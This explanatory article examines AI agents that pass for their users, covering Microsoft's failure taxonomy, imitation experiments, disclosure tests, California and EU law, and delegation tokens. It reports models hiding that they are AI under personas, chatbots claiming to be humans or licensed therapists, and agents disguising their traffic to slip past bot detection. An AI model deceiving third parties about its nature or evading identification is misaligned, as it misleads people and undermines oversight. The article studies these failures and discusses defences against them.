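# User impersonation by AI agents acting on a person's behalf

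## What it means for an agent to impersonate its user

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, booking rooms or buying things, towards a goal that someone has given it. The person it acts for is its user. Much of this work involves third parties, such as the colleague who gets an email or the restaurant that takes a booking. They often cannot see that an agent is involved, so they may mistake it for the user or another person and act on that mistake. Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, named this failure "user impersonation" in April 2025. It raises questions about disclosure (what third parties should learn about the agent), identity (how an online service can tell an agent from its user) and accountability (who is responsible for what the agent did).

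The red team that supplied the name also gave an example. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues imagine an organisation that gives each employee an agent for chores such as scheduling meetings. Each agent writes as the employee it serves. A new employee writes to a colleague, whom we can call Alice, to arrange a meeting, and Alice's agent answers. The newcomer does not realise this and mentions something important, such as that a client is about to leave. The agent does nothing with the news because its task is only to find a free slot. The newcomer thinks he has told Alice, but she has heard nothing, and nobody acts on the news.

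The harm here came from what the newcomer took the agent to be. The agent did its job without malfunctioning, and no one hacked anything.

Products that could cause such a mix-up are now on general sale. ChatGPT gained the ability to send email from a user's own Gmail or Outlook account in June 2026, a TechRadar reviewer found (*I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*). OpenAI's Dots, personal agents unveiled that September, keep working across a user's connected apps after the user has left, though they ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Both Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can reach a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). *Delegation Rights* (2026) uses the term "account-level proxies" for such agents, which draft messages, fill in forms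 and carry out errands inside the user's own account once the user authorises them. A message sent from Alice's account carries her name and address even if an agent wrote it.

### Microsoft's definition

Bryan and colleagues define user impersonation as occurring when an agent "intentionally or deliberately impersonates a human user" and does not disclose that it is an AI. They expect this to lead to confusion or, if someone deliberately abuses the ability, to attacks such as phishing (fraudulent messages that look trustworthy).

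Microsoft classifies user impersonation as an "existing" safety failure, alongside hallucination and the amplification of bias. It distinguishes safety failures, which often harm users or society at large, from security failures, in which a system loses its confidentiality, availability or integrity. Existing failures have already occurred in other AI systems but matter more once agents are involved, while "novel" failures are unique to agents.

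That placement seems right, because chatbots passed for people before they could manage a calendar, and the scheduling example involves no attacker. According to the red team, agents add personalisation, which makes them more likely to pass for a real person, and they can do more, which makes the consequences worse.

The word "intentionally" is harder to defend. In the scheduling example, Alice wants fewer emails and her employer chose to have the agents write as the employees, but nobody set out to fool the newcomer or lose his message. If the definition requires an intention to deceive, it excludes Microsoft's own example. If it requires only that somebody chose to have an agent write in a person's name, the example fits, but the word adds little. (The two adverbs are synonyms, and "intentionally or inadvertently" would suit the example much better, though whether the red team meant that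 is a guess.) A more useful test is whether the agent passed as a human user and whether the third party got any notice that it was an AI. Intention still matters for blame and for telling fraud from a careless roll-out, but it doesn't affect whether Alice hears about the client.

In June 2026 Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced a second edition with seven further failure modes. They cover:

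- tampering with the plugins and other components that an agent draws on
- hijacking of the agent's goal
- false claims of identity or permission between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- contamination of a long session with misleading material
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- leaks of the agent's own internal design

None of them concerns a person who mistakes an agent for its user. The false claims of identity are the closest, but in those cases a compromised agent misleads another agent.

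The second edition draws on a year of tests against deployed systems, whereas Microsoft called the first "largely forward-looking". The new entry, however, is an imagined case, and the main findings Microsoft reports from that year of testing don't mention anything like it. We can conclude little from this omission, because red teamers play the attacker and are unlikely to find a failure that needs no attacker.

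### Three false beliefs

The newcomer mistakenly believes that he is writing to Alice, that he is writing to a human, and that Alice approved the replies he gets. Anyone who takes an agent for Alice also takes it for a human, but otherwise each mistake can occur without the others, and correcting one may not correct the rest.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent at the software company Cursor that answered customers under the invented human name "Sam". There was no real Sam to impersonate, but customers mistakenly thought that a human was writing with the company's approval. This clearly counts as user impersonation on a broad reading of Microsoft's wording, where passing as any human is enough, but not on a narrow reading, because "Sam" was not a user.

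If Alice's agent has its own mailbox and signs as "Alice's assistant", nobody will mistake it for Alice, but many people will think it is a human assistant, because that is what the phrase meant until recently. The red team's recommendation that every agent have a unique identifier leaves the same gap, because the identifier helps people who read the logs but doesn't help the newcomer unless somebody shows it to him.

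When a human secretary signs Alice's letters, the reader is wrong to think that Alice wrote them but right to think that a human did. The secretary normally has Alice's authority, and few people would call this impersonation. One reason may be that the reader's mistake does so little harm. A secretary who learns that a client is leaving will tell Alice, even though the news has nothing to do with her diary, whereas a scheduling agent may not. This suggests that the harm in Microsoft's example comes less from the false name than from what the newcomer inferred from it, that his reader would understand the news and act on it. If the agent had forwarded everything outside its task to Alice, the firm would have lost nothing, though the newcomer would still have held all three false beliefs. Some will still object to deceiving him, but that objection is separate from the one about lost information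 and needs its own argument.

In the most awkward case, Alice's agent writes a reply and she presses "send" without reading it. She took the last step herself and, in a thin sense, approved the text. Calling this impersonation is a stretch, since people have always put their names to letters that others drafted. Yet a recipient who assumes that Alice knows what her message says is wrong, and will find out when he mentions it to her. Bryan and colleagues list a related failure, in which a user allows an agent to send an email although the approval request shows neither the recipients nor the contents. An approval step protects the recipient only as far as the user knows what she is approving.

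People can also still believe that Alice approved even when the agent's role is fully disclosed. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025) studies AI stand-ins that attend meetings in place of absent colleagues. Participants reported that the stand-in's responses influenced their decisions. The paper recommends that the stand-in begin with a disclaimer that its contributions may or may not reflect what the absent person thinks. *From Role to Person* (2026) is stricter about "twin agents", which represent a particular colleague to others while that colleague is away. It says such an agent should never impersonate the colleague or commit actions on the colleague's behalf. The ban on impersonation is easy to accept, but the ban on committing actions would rule out much of what people want a personal agent for.

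Two other failures resemble user impersonation in name or in some of their elements. In agent impersonation, which Microsoft lists as a novel security failure, a malicious agent poses as a legitimate one. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the term "trusted agent spoofing" for what appears to be the same attack, in which an impostor poses as a legitimate agent or registered service so that other agents, services or users trust the instructions it injects. In the second failure, a person deceives an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that listed its owner's emails for a stranger who had invoked the owner's name.

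### Whether an agent can pass for a particular person

People who know Alice may not notice that an agent is impersonating her. Several groups have tested this in text chats, and the results are not very reassuring, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) introduced the Personal Imitation Game, a variant of Alan Turing's test. Three people who know one another join a chat under aliases. One of them, the interrogator, must work out which of the other two is a named friend (the target) and which is an impersonator. They have up to ten minutes to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal quiz questions. The researchers first ran the game with only humans, in ten groups of three. Interrogators picked the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%),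 which is close to chance. So even friends may struggle to recognize one another from ten minutes of text on a neutral subject.

The researchers then built a system to play as the paper's lead author. It drew on about 434,000 messages from ten years of his conversations on six platforms, plus a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a short autobiography. For each reply, the system retrieved the 50 most relevant passages from his old conversations and put them, along with the other material about him, into a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that has since been retired. The researchers did not train the model further. The judges were 20 friends and colleagues who had known the author for two to thirteen years and did not know that an AI was playing.

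When the system competed with a human friend who was imitating the author, interrogators took the system for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, but this does not show that the system was indistinguishable from the man. With 20 rounds, the true rate at which friends pick the real author could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the system could be as convincing as he is or a poor copy. Wellyanto and colleagues offer the figures as a hypothesis for larger studies. The author was also answering two chats at once in those 20 games, so he may not have written as he usually does.

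The interviews afterwards are perhaps more informative than the scores. Asked directly, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected an AI. Those who noticed something odd mostly complained that the system overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, repeated a pet phrase in the same format, and said "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation, when he usually says it at the end. It also didn't push back when someone called it incompetent, although he would have.

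How well the judge knows the person seems to matter a good deal. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used one volunteer's private messages, again spanning about ten years. They put 60 questions to the volunteer and to several systems built on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and asked judges to rank the answers by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Seven acquaintances, all friends of at least three years, put the real answer first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked one system's answers significantly above the volunteer's own. This is a case study, with one volunteer and twelve judges, but it bears directly on the scheduling example. A new employee is close to a stranger, because he has never seen how Alice writes and so has nothing to compare her agent's messages with.

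*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), an older experiment, gave acquaintances a better chance of spotting the machine than the Personal Imitation Game did. Its 114 participants chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The best imitation, a small open model trained on the person's messages and given a memory of past events, passed as the person in 44% of chats. Real people passed in 71%, so participants mistook their own acquaintances for machines more than a quarter of the time. Models given a prompt and a sample of chat instead of this training passed in at most 25%.

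All three experiments used models from 2024. The models of late 2026 are far more capable and very likely better at impersonation, but how much better is unclear because results vary a great deal with the set-up. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that success depends on the model, the effort put into the prompt and the author, with some people easier to mimic than others.

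In the office case, though, mimicry may hardly matter. The experiments hid names and addresses, and the participants knew that they had to judge who was real. The newcomer gets a message from Alice's own account about whether Tuesday at three would suit. The account identifies the sender as Alice, and the message is too short and routine to show a personal style. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that people in ordinary conversation tend to believe that others are who they claim to be, so a system that fools suspicious judges would probably pass more easily in daily life. They also mention a plugin that OpenAI released in August 2026, which lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The other people in those conversations receive no notice that the user has connected it.

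### Recorded incidents

The best evidence so far from outside the laboratory is a study of 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected from two public repositories of AI failures. They sorted the incidents into twelve overlapping categories. One of these, "unclear agent role", covers incidents in which people did not know they were dealing with an AI or what role it was acting in. They found 88 such incidents, 63 at low autonomy, where a person took part at each step, and 25 at high autonomy, where the agent took the lead.

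The low-autonomy cases include chatbots on a Meta platform that claimed to be licensed therapists, and a chatbot that assured a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there. The high-autonomy cases include a bot that answered questions on Reddit for about a week before an engineer identified it. Readers who had been upvoting its comments had not noticed that it was a bot. In all these cases, people mistook a machine for a human being or for a qualified professional. None of the incidents that the researchers describe under this heading involves an agent that someone mistook for the particular person it served.

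That does not make the newcomer's mistake rare. The repositories contain publicly reported cases, and news outlets seldom report a message sent to the wrong person inside a company, or ever report an impersonation that nobody notices. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a description of the public record, not as an estimate of how often such failures happen. The figures of 63 and 25 also do not suggest that more autonomous agents are safer in this respect, since the whole collection contains 453 low-autonomy incidents and only 242 high-autonomy ones.

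## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI agent

An AI agent acting for a user could tell the people it deals with that it is an AI, that it acts for the user, and what it may decide or do on the user's behalf. It could disclose all this in its first message or wait until somebody asks. Most of the testing so far, and much of the law, concerns only whether the agent discloses that it is an AI.

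Knowing that an AI answers Alice's mail might not have saved the client, because he could still have assumed that it passes on anything important, as a secretary would. Wang and colleagues classify such uncertainty about an agent's authority under unclear roles. Another line saying that the agent only books meetings and that Alice does not read these messages would have helped the client.

### Disclosure on request

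*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) proposes that, at a minimum, an AI system should say it is an AI whenever someone asks it directly. The system may still play a maths tutor or a girlfriend, but it may not claim to be human. The team, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, want developers to build this behaviour into the model because companies that deploy it can omit an on-screen label, and phone calls have no screen to show one. Disclosing only when asked also spares people who enjoy role-play from constant reminders.

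The role-play argument is weak for an agent that writes to third parties. Unlike someone who chats with an AI companion, the newcomer did not choose the illusion. The proposal also does not help people who never think to ask, as Gausen and colleagues concede, and the newcomer had no reason to ask. Wellyanto and colleagues, whose experiment depended on hiding an AI, recommend that real products generally disclose the AI and obtain consent.

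To test whether models meet even the minimum, Gausen and colleagues asked six text models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, in 20 different ways whether they were AI. They combined each version of the question with 35 system prompts (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model) and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 trials per model. Evasive answers counted as failures. When the prompt described a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed nearly every time. When it gave them a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most disclosed less than half the time. When it also included an instruction not to say that they were AI, every model disclosed in under 1.5% of trials. Adding an instruction always to disclose when asked still left the rate under hostile prompts below 25%.

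The persona result is the most relevant to Alice. Nobody told her agent to lie, but telling it to write as Alice is telling it to adopt a persona. But the test only put single questions in English to models that are now old, and none of the questions asked whom the model was acting for. An agent might readily say that it is an AI and still leave the newcomer unsure whom it acts for.

The institute's follow-up, *RealityTest* (2026), removed some of these limits. It collected 3,152 questions, in five languages, from 784 people in 49 countries, and put the direct ones to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time, Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.6 66%, and GPT-4o, the one OpenAI model in the earlier test, 13%. A single sentence forbidding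 disclosure cut the rates of the best performers to between 3% and 27%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Two further results are reasons not to rely on people asking whether they are dealing with an AI. The wording of a question explained more of the variation between answers than the choice of model did, so even a generally honest model may not give a straight answer to some phrasings. Also, only 31% of survey participants' questions were direct, even though they had been told to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Another 37% of the responses contained no attempt to find out, though some of those came from people who misunderstood the task. An unsuspecting colleague would presumably ask even less often.

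A deployer who wants an agent to disclose that it is an AI can make this more likely by adding one sentence to its instructions. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open-weight models (models anyone can download) where their expertise came from, without asking whether they were AI. With neutral instructions, they acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers. With a professional persona, such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser, the average fell to 36%. When Diep told models with the neurosurgeon persona to answer honestly if asked about their true nature, disclosure rose from 23% to 67%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty barely raised it.

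A single sentence can therefore repair much of the damage from a careless set-up, or hide the AI almost completely. If deployers are left to choose, third parties depend on their goodwill, which is the usual argument for a legal duty to disclose.

### California's bot law

California has had a law on undisclosed bots since 2019, in sections 17940 to 17943 of its Business and Professions Code. The central provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (2019), prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California, but only if all of these conditions hold:

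- The account is a "bot", meaning an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person.
- Whoever uses the bot intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
- The deception serves to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

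A user who gives clear and conspicuous notice that the account is a bot is not liable.

Alice's scheduling agent meets none of these conditions. Nobody meant to mislead the newcomer, the agent's messages about free slots were true, and nothing was for sale. Her account is probably not a bot either, if she still writes a fair share of the mail sent from it.

The account condition also exempts much worse conduct. Suppose Alice has her agent sell her car from her own email account, and on her instructions it poses as her and invents a rival bidder. This involves an intent to mislead, deception about content and a sale. But if Alice also uses the account for her ordinary correspondence, a person is behind many of its messages, so the bot law does not apply, though the general law of fraud may well apply. The legislature wrote the definition for bots that have their own accounts, but a personal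 agent usually works inside its user's account.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), by Assembly Member Wilson, would have closed much of this gap. It dropped the conditions about intent, deception and sales. It also extended "bot" to any automated online account or application that a reasonable person could take for a human, if a human was not behind substantially all of its output or the output came from generative AI. This wording could have covered the agent itself, even if others also used the account. Anyone using such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot in its first message, answered truthfully when asked what it was and did not mislead people about this. Each violation could have led to a $1,000 penalty.

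According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, the 2018 legislature had worried mainly about bots that swayed buyers and voters, while chatbots could now pass for people in many other settings. The bill passed the Assembly, but a committee held it in August 2025 and it went no further. Even if it had become law, it might not have covered the newcomer, because it kept a definition of "online" that includes only public-facing websites and applications, and a company's internal mail is arguably neither. It also didn't require a bot to name the person it acted for.

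California did legislate on one narrower kind of impersonation. In 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments, apparently written by AI, opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written any comments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The governor signed a bill in response on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids knowingly using AI to make it appear that a real person has dealt with a government agency, for instance by sending it a comment, when that person has not. It also specifies that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings and similar matters.

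Those laws still let people use agents for their own dealings with government, as long as the volume is about what an ordinary person could produce. If Alice asks her agent to write to the regulator and it signs her name, the new law appears to permit this and does not require the letter to mention the AI. It is illegal for a consultant's system to sign her name without her knowledge. The legislature therefore protected agencies from wrongly believing that Alice approved a message, but not from wrongly believing that she wrote it. That seems sensible for public comments, since a regulator mainly needs to know whether the resident holds the view.

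### The European Union's rule

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they are informed that it is an AI. The provider is the body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The duty applies regardless of intent and is not limited to interactions about a sale or a vote. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

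The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) specifically address agents, including those that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. Such agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". When providers cannot predict whom an agent will contact, as is often the case, they should build and instruct it to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

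The duty to name the user has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the user comes from the Commission's interpretation in its guidelines, which are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the guidelines become applicable only when the Commission formally adopts them, after translation into all EU languages, though Article 50 applies regardless. A provider whose agent says it is an AI but never mentions Alice could argue that it has done all the Act requires.

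#### Email and human review

The duty applies only to direct interaction with AI, which can take place by email. The European Commission lists email among the channels for such interaction, and gives a label at the top of an agent's email as an example of proper notice. The duty doesn't cover traditional out-of-office replies, which involve no AI, or messages that a human has "properly reviewed and sent" as the main correspondent. But it still applies if a human merely had the chance to review the message. If Alice presses "send" on a reply without reading it, she has hardly reviewed it, so on the most natural reading the recipient should still get a notice.

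The Commission also says that a line in the terms and conditions is not enough notice on its own, nor is a watermark that only software can detect, nor a vague reference to an "assistant". An agent that signs as "Alice's assistant" would therefore not give enough notice.

The guidelines combine the two approaches to timing. An agent must disclose that it is an AI by its first interaction with each new person, and again when anyone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it. Under these rules, the agent should have included a notice in its first reply to the newcomer. If he overlooked it, the agent should have told him again after his confiding remark about the client, which was a fairly clear sign that he thought he was writing to Alice. However, an agent built to find free slots might not recognise that sign.

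#### When the AI is obvious

A provider need not give notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. An average member of the likely audience must have almost no doubt that AI is being used, and knowing in general that agents exist is not enough.

The exception for obvious cases fits the newcomer badly, and it would fit a client outside the firm even worse. Alice's employer would probably cite one of the Commission's own examples of obviousness, an internal assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI, and argue that when every employee has a scheduling agent, everyone knows that agents answer the mail. But the example concerns people who open an assistant and ask it questions. The newcomer didn't open an assistant. He received a reply under a colleague's name, and he may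 not have had any training yet.

#### Private users

If Alice uses a personal agent to write to her landlord, the Act imposes no duty on her, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Article 50(1) does not bind a business user either, unless the business developed the system itself or otherwise counts as its provider. The company that supplies Alice's agent is still bound.

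Placing the duty on the provider makes sense because one design decision can reach every recipient, but the duty is hard to meet. The Commission expects people to be "effectively and consistently informed" whoever the users are, yet the best models in *RealityTest* mostly stopped disclosing after one sentence from a deployer. A provider that relies on the model to disclose is unlikely to meet that standard. A label that the software adds to every outgoing message looks safer, but somebody still has to work out who will receive those messages. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls identifying and notifying everyone affected by an agent with broad access "a non-trivial engineering and governance challenge".

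### The cost of disclosure

The main objection to disclosure is that people treat an agent, and therefore its user, worse once they know it is an AI. There is good evidence for this. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a recurrent "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial, and they are more willing to exploit it and feel less guilty about doing so.

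*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured how much people lose when others think they are AI, using a game with 2,234 participants. Groups of three had to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, and nobody knew how they were labelled on the others' screens. In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round. Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. Players who faced one opponent with each label typically opened by offering the "Human" about 3.3 points and the "AI" about 2.5.

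Naming the user could help if people are kinder to an AI when they know that a human will bear the loss. The researchers tested this by telling some groups that the AI players acted on behalf of humans. The gap was £0.148 per round in those groups, only slightly smaller than the £0.160 when the AI supposedly acted for itself. The data leave room for a modest effect, and Godazgar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people responded more favourably when a human stood to gain. Still, the fuller notice that the Commission wants may not spare Alice the penalty.

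The penalty depends on the situation, though. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Participants knew their partner was a chatbot, and they often betrayed it even when it opened cooperatively. When the two could communicate, even in a single exchange, cooperation held up. It depended on a chance to agree on a rule and an agent that then kept to it. This suggests that an agent can regain some goodwill if its notice also explains what it will do, which the newcomer didn't know anyway.

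Both experiments also gave players something to gain at the other's expense. But the newcomer gains nothing by cheating Alice's agent over a meeting time, so there is little reason to expect an 18% penalty, or perhaps any, in routine correspondence. The penalty could be considerable in a salary negotiation or the sale of a car.

Even there, the case for secrecy is weak. If a buyer would offer less on learning that an agent is selling the car, hiding the agent obtains money that the buyer would have refused to pay. The best counterargument is that the buyer's refusal is unfair. In Godazgar's experiment, the players labelled as AI were people making their own decisions, and they lost money because of the label. Some people also use agents because a disability makes the task hard, and a penalty on agents hurts them too. That unfairness deserves attention, but concealment would only shift the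 harm to third parties, who cannot guard against a mistake they don't know they are making.

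## Showing online services who is acting, the agent or the user

Much of what an agent sends is never read by a person. When Alice's scheduling agent books a meeting room, it sends the request to a booking service, which checks whether the request comes from a valid account but not who is using the account. The service can therefore treat the agent as Alice as easily as the newcomer did.

This happens in two ways. The agent may work in a browser where Alice has already logged in, so the site treats every click as hers. Or it may hold her credentials, such as her password or an access token, which identifies who is making a request and what they may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that develops login standards, reports that services often log an agent's request exactly as they would the user's own.

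Some agents connect through OAuth, the system behind the screens that ask whether one app may use another. The connecting software then has its own identifier, which the service can record. South considers this identifier uninformative because it does not distinguish an agent from ordinary software. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, has even allowed software to register for an identifier without being linked to a real developer or company.

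### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), the internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one token for another, already distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, one party receives another's rights within a defined context and is "indistinguishable" from that other party there. Under delegation, it keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it is acting for someone else.

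Impersonation in this sense does not imply wrongdoing, and an IT department may set it up on purpose. Nobody has to be deceived, whereas Microsoft's "user impersonation" does require deception. The token can also be quite restrictive, allowing one kind of action for an hour or for a single use.

To get a token for the agent, software sends the company's login server a "subject token" that represents Alice. If it sends nothing else, the server can issue only an impersonation token. If it also sends an "actor token" that represents the agent, the server can issue a delegation token, which carries both identities, though the standard leaves that choice to the server. Alice's token may list who is allowed to act for her, and the server can check that list before issuing a token.

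### One booking, two tokens

Suppose the agent books a room at an outside venue that charges for cancellations. Reduced to its essentials, an impersonation token looks like this:

```
{
  "aud": "venue-booking",
  "scope": "make-bookings",
  "sub": "alice"
}
```

Here "aud" (audience) is the service that should accept the token, "scope" is what the holder may do, and "sub" (subject) is the person whose rights are in use. A delegation token adds the actor:

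```
{
  "aud": "venue-booking",
  "scope": "make-bookings",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "alice-scheduling-agent" }
}
```

Real tokens also include an issuer and an expiry time, and the issuer typically signs them to prevent tampering.

The agent asks for a room on Tuesday at three. The venue accepts either token because Alice is allowed to make bookings. Nobody turns up, and the venue charges Alice, who replies that she never booked a room.

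With the impersonation token, the venue's log contains only Alice's name, so the booking could have come from her, her agent, or a thief who had stolen the token. The login server may have recorded which software asked for the token, but the venue cannot see that record. With the delegation token, the venue can log both names and show that somebody presented a valid token issued for this agent to act for Alice. This does not quite prove that the agent made the request, because anyone who holds an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. South points to a stricter set of rules, written for banking and similar services, that ties each token to the software that received it.

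The type of credential the agent holds also affects how its access can be stopped. If the agent has Alice's password, she has to change it to stop the agent, which also cuts off everything else that uses it. If the agent has an impersonation token, the login server may be able to cancel that token, but the venue cannot refuse the agent while admitting Alice, because their requests look the same. With a delegation token, the venue can refuse any request that lists the agent as the actor without affecting Alice's own access.

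Cancelling a token may still not stop the agent in time. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between them. If Alice's company cancels the original token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company's system passes the cancellation on. Cancelling a token also doesn't cancel a room the agent has already booked.

### Agents that pass tasks to other agents

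South argues that delegation should replace impersonation, mainly because logging both identities lets investigators trace an action to the person who authorised it and the agent that carried it out. Existing tools can support delegation fairly well inside one company, where a single login server can identify both the user and the agent. Delegation is harder to support when the agent hands part of the job to an agent at another company.

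Alice's agent might ask a travel company's agent to find a venue, and the travel company's agent then makes the booking. RFC 8693 lets this chain be recorded by nesting the actors, with the current actor outermost. But when deciding whether to allow the request, the venue must consider only Alice and the current actor, because the earlier actors are included just for information. South wants the venue to be able to verify the whole chain back to Alice, and wants each agent to pass on no more permission than the next one needs.

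Agents can narrow permissions along the chain in two main ways. They can ask a central server for a more limited token at every step, which makes cancellation simpler but slows the process. Or they can use token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. But if Alice then withdraws her permission, there is no clear way to reach the copies that agents have already passed on. South calls this problem largely unsolved and suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of operations, to limit the damage if cancellation comes late.

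An agent shared by a team, such as one in a chat channel, may act for several people with different permissions. South knew of no popular protocol that supports this.

### What agents on the market do

Few of the agents on sale at the end of 2025 made themselves easy to identify. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers:

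- For 21 of them, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.
- Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to check their traffic.
- Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers and connected from home or local addresses.
- One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

The figure of 21 is based on missing documentation. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved, so some may disclose anyway, and practice may have changed since. Looking like Chrome does not prove an intention to deceive, since an agent running in a Chrome-based browser on Alice's laptop will look like Chrome unless its developer changes something. There is stronger evidence of intent for one agent, Browser Use, whose makers advertised its ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

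If agents do not identify themselves, websites can try to detect them. A recent experiment suggests that this is quite feasible, at least for now, although South had earlier thought it nearly impossible to tell a browser agent's actions from its user's. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website for booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They ran each of seven agents through it 1,000 times and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell the agents from the students and from one another.

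Technical details of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, gave a mediocre score of 0.82 on a scale where 1 means no errors. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement gave 0.999. Several agents pasted whole passages into text boxes, and one, Manus, typed with about 1.4 milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and much less regularly. Agents also scrolled in jumps. In the researchers' test, Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one of the same seven agents.

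The detector earned its near-perfect score on the same agents, tasks and website it was trained on. It could do much worse with a new agent, or with a familiar one that types differently. Claude's browser agent normally filled in text boxes without pressing any keys, but it typed when the prompt told it to. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people. A site that acts on such signs might also turn away people whose software fills in forms for them. Even a perfect detector could tell a site only that an agent such as Claude is filling in the form, not whether a particular user sent the agent.

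### Proposals for identifying agents

Agents could instead carry proof of what they are. The proposals differ mainly in how much the venue would learn.

The most modest option is an identifier that shows an AI agent was involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chan and co-authors as a source of this idea. South would want the identifier to pick out the particular running copy of the agent and to include system details such as its model and version. This would help the venue report a malfunction, but Alice would not appear in the record unless something else linked her to the agent.

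South's preferred solution, authenticated delegation, supplies that link. The delegation token in the booking example is a simple version of it. This approach suits services where Alice has an account, but much of the web has no accounts, and an agent that only clicks through pages never requests a token.

A third proposal, Web Bot Auth, is for that part of the web. The company that runs the agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key. This is much harder to fake than a line of text that identifies the browser as Chrome. But the signature identifies only the company's agent. A valid signature from OpenAI would show the venue that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not that Alice had sent the agent. Signing is also voluntary, so operators who want to hide can choose not to do it.

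Blycha and colleagues go furthest, proposing that agents be registered before they can do business. They compare agents to companies and vehicles, which must be registered before they can trade or use the road. Each entry would identify a legally responsible person and the limits of the agent's authority. Their best argument concerns orphan agents, whose operators have died, dissolved or never revealed themselves. If services admitted only registered agents, nobody would have to search for the owner after an agent caused damage. They also describe legal scholar Kevin Werbach's three-tier scheme, which ranges from a basic identifier to full registration with a bond to cover losses.

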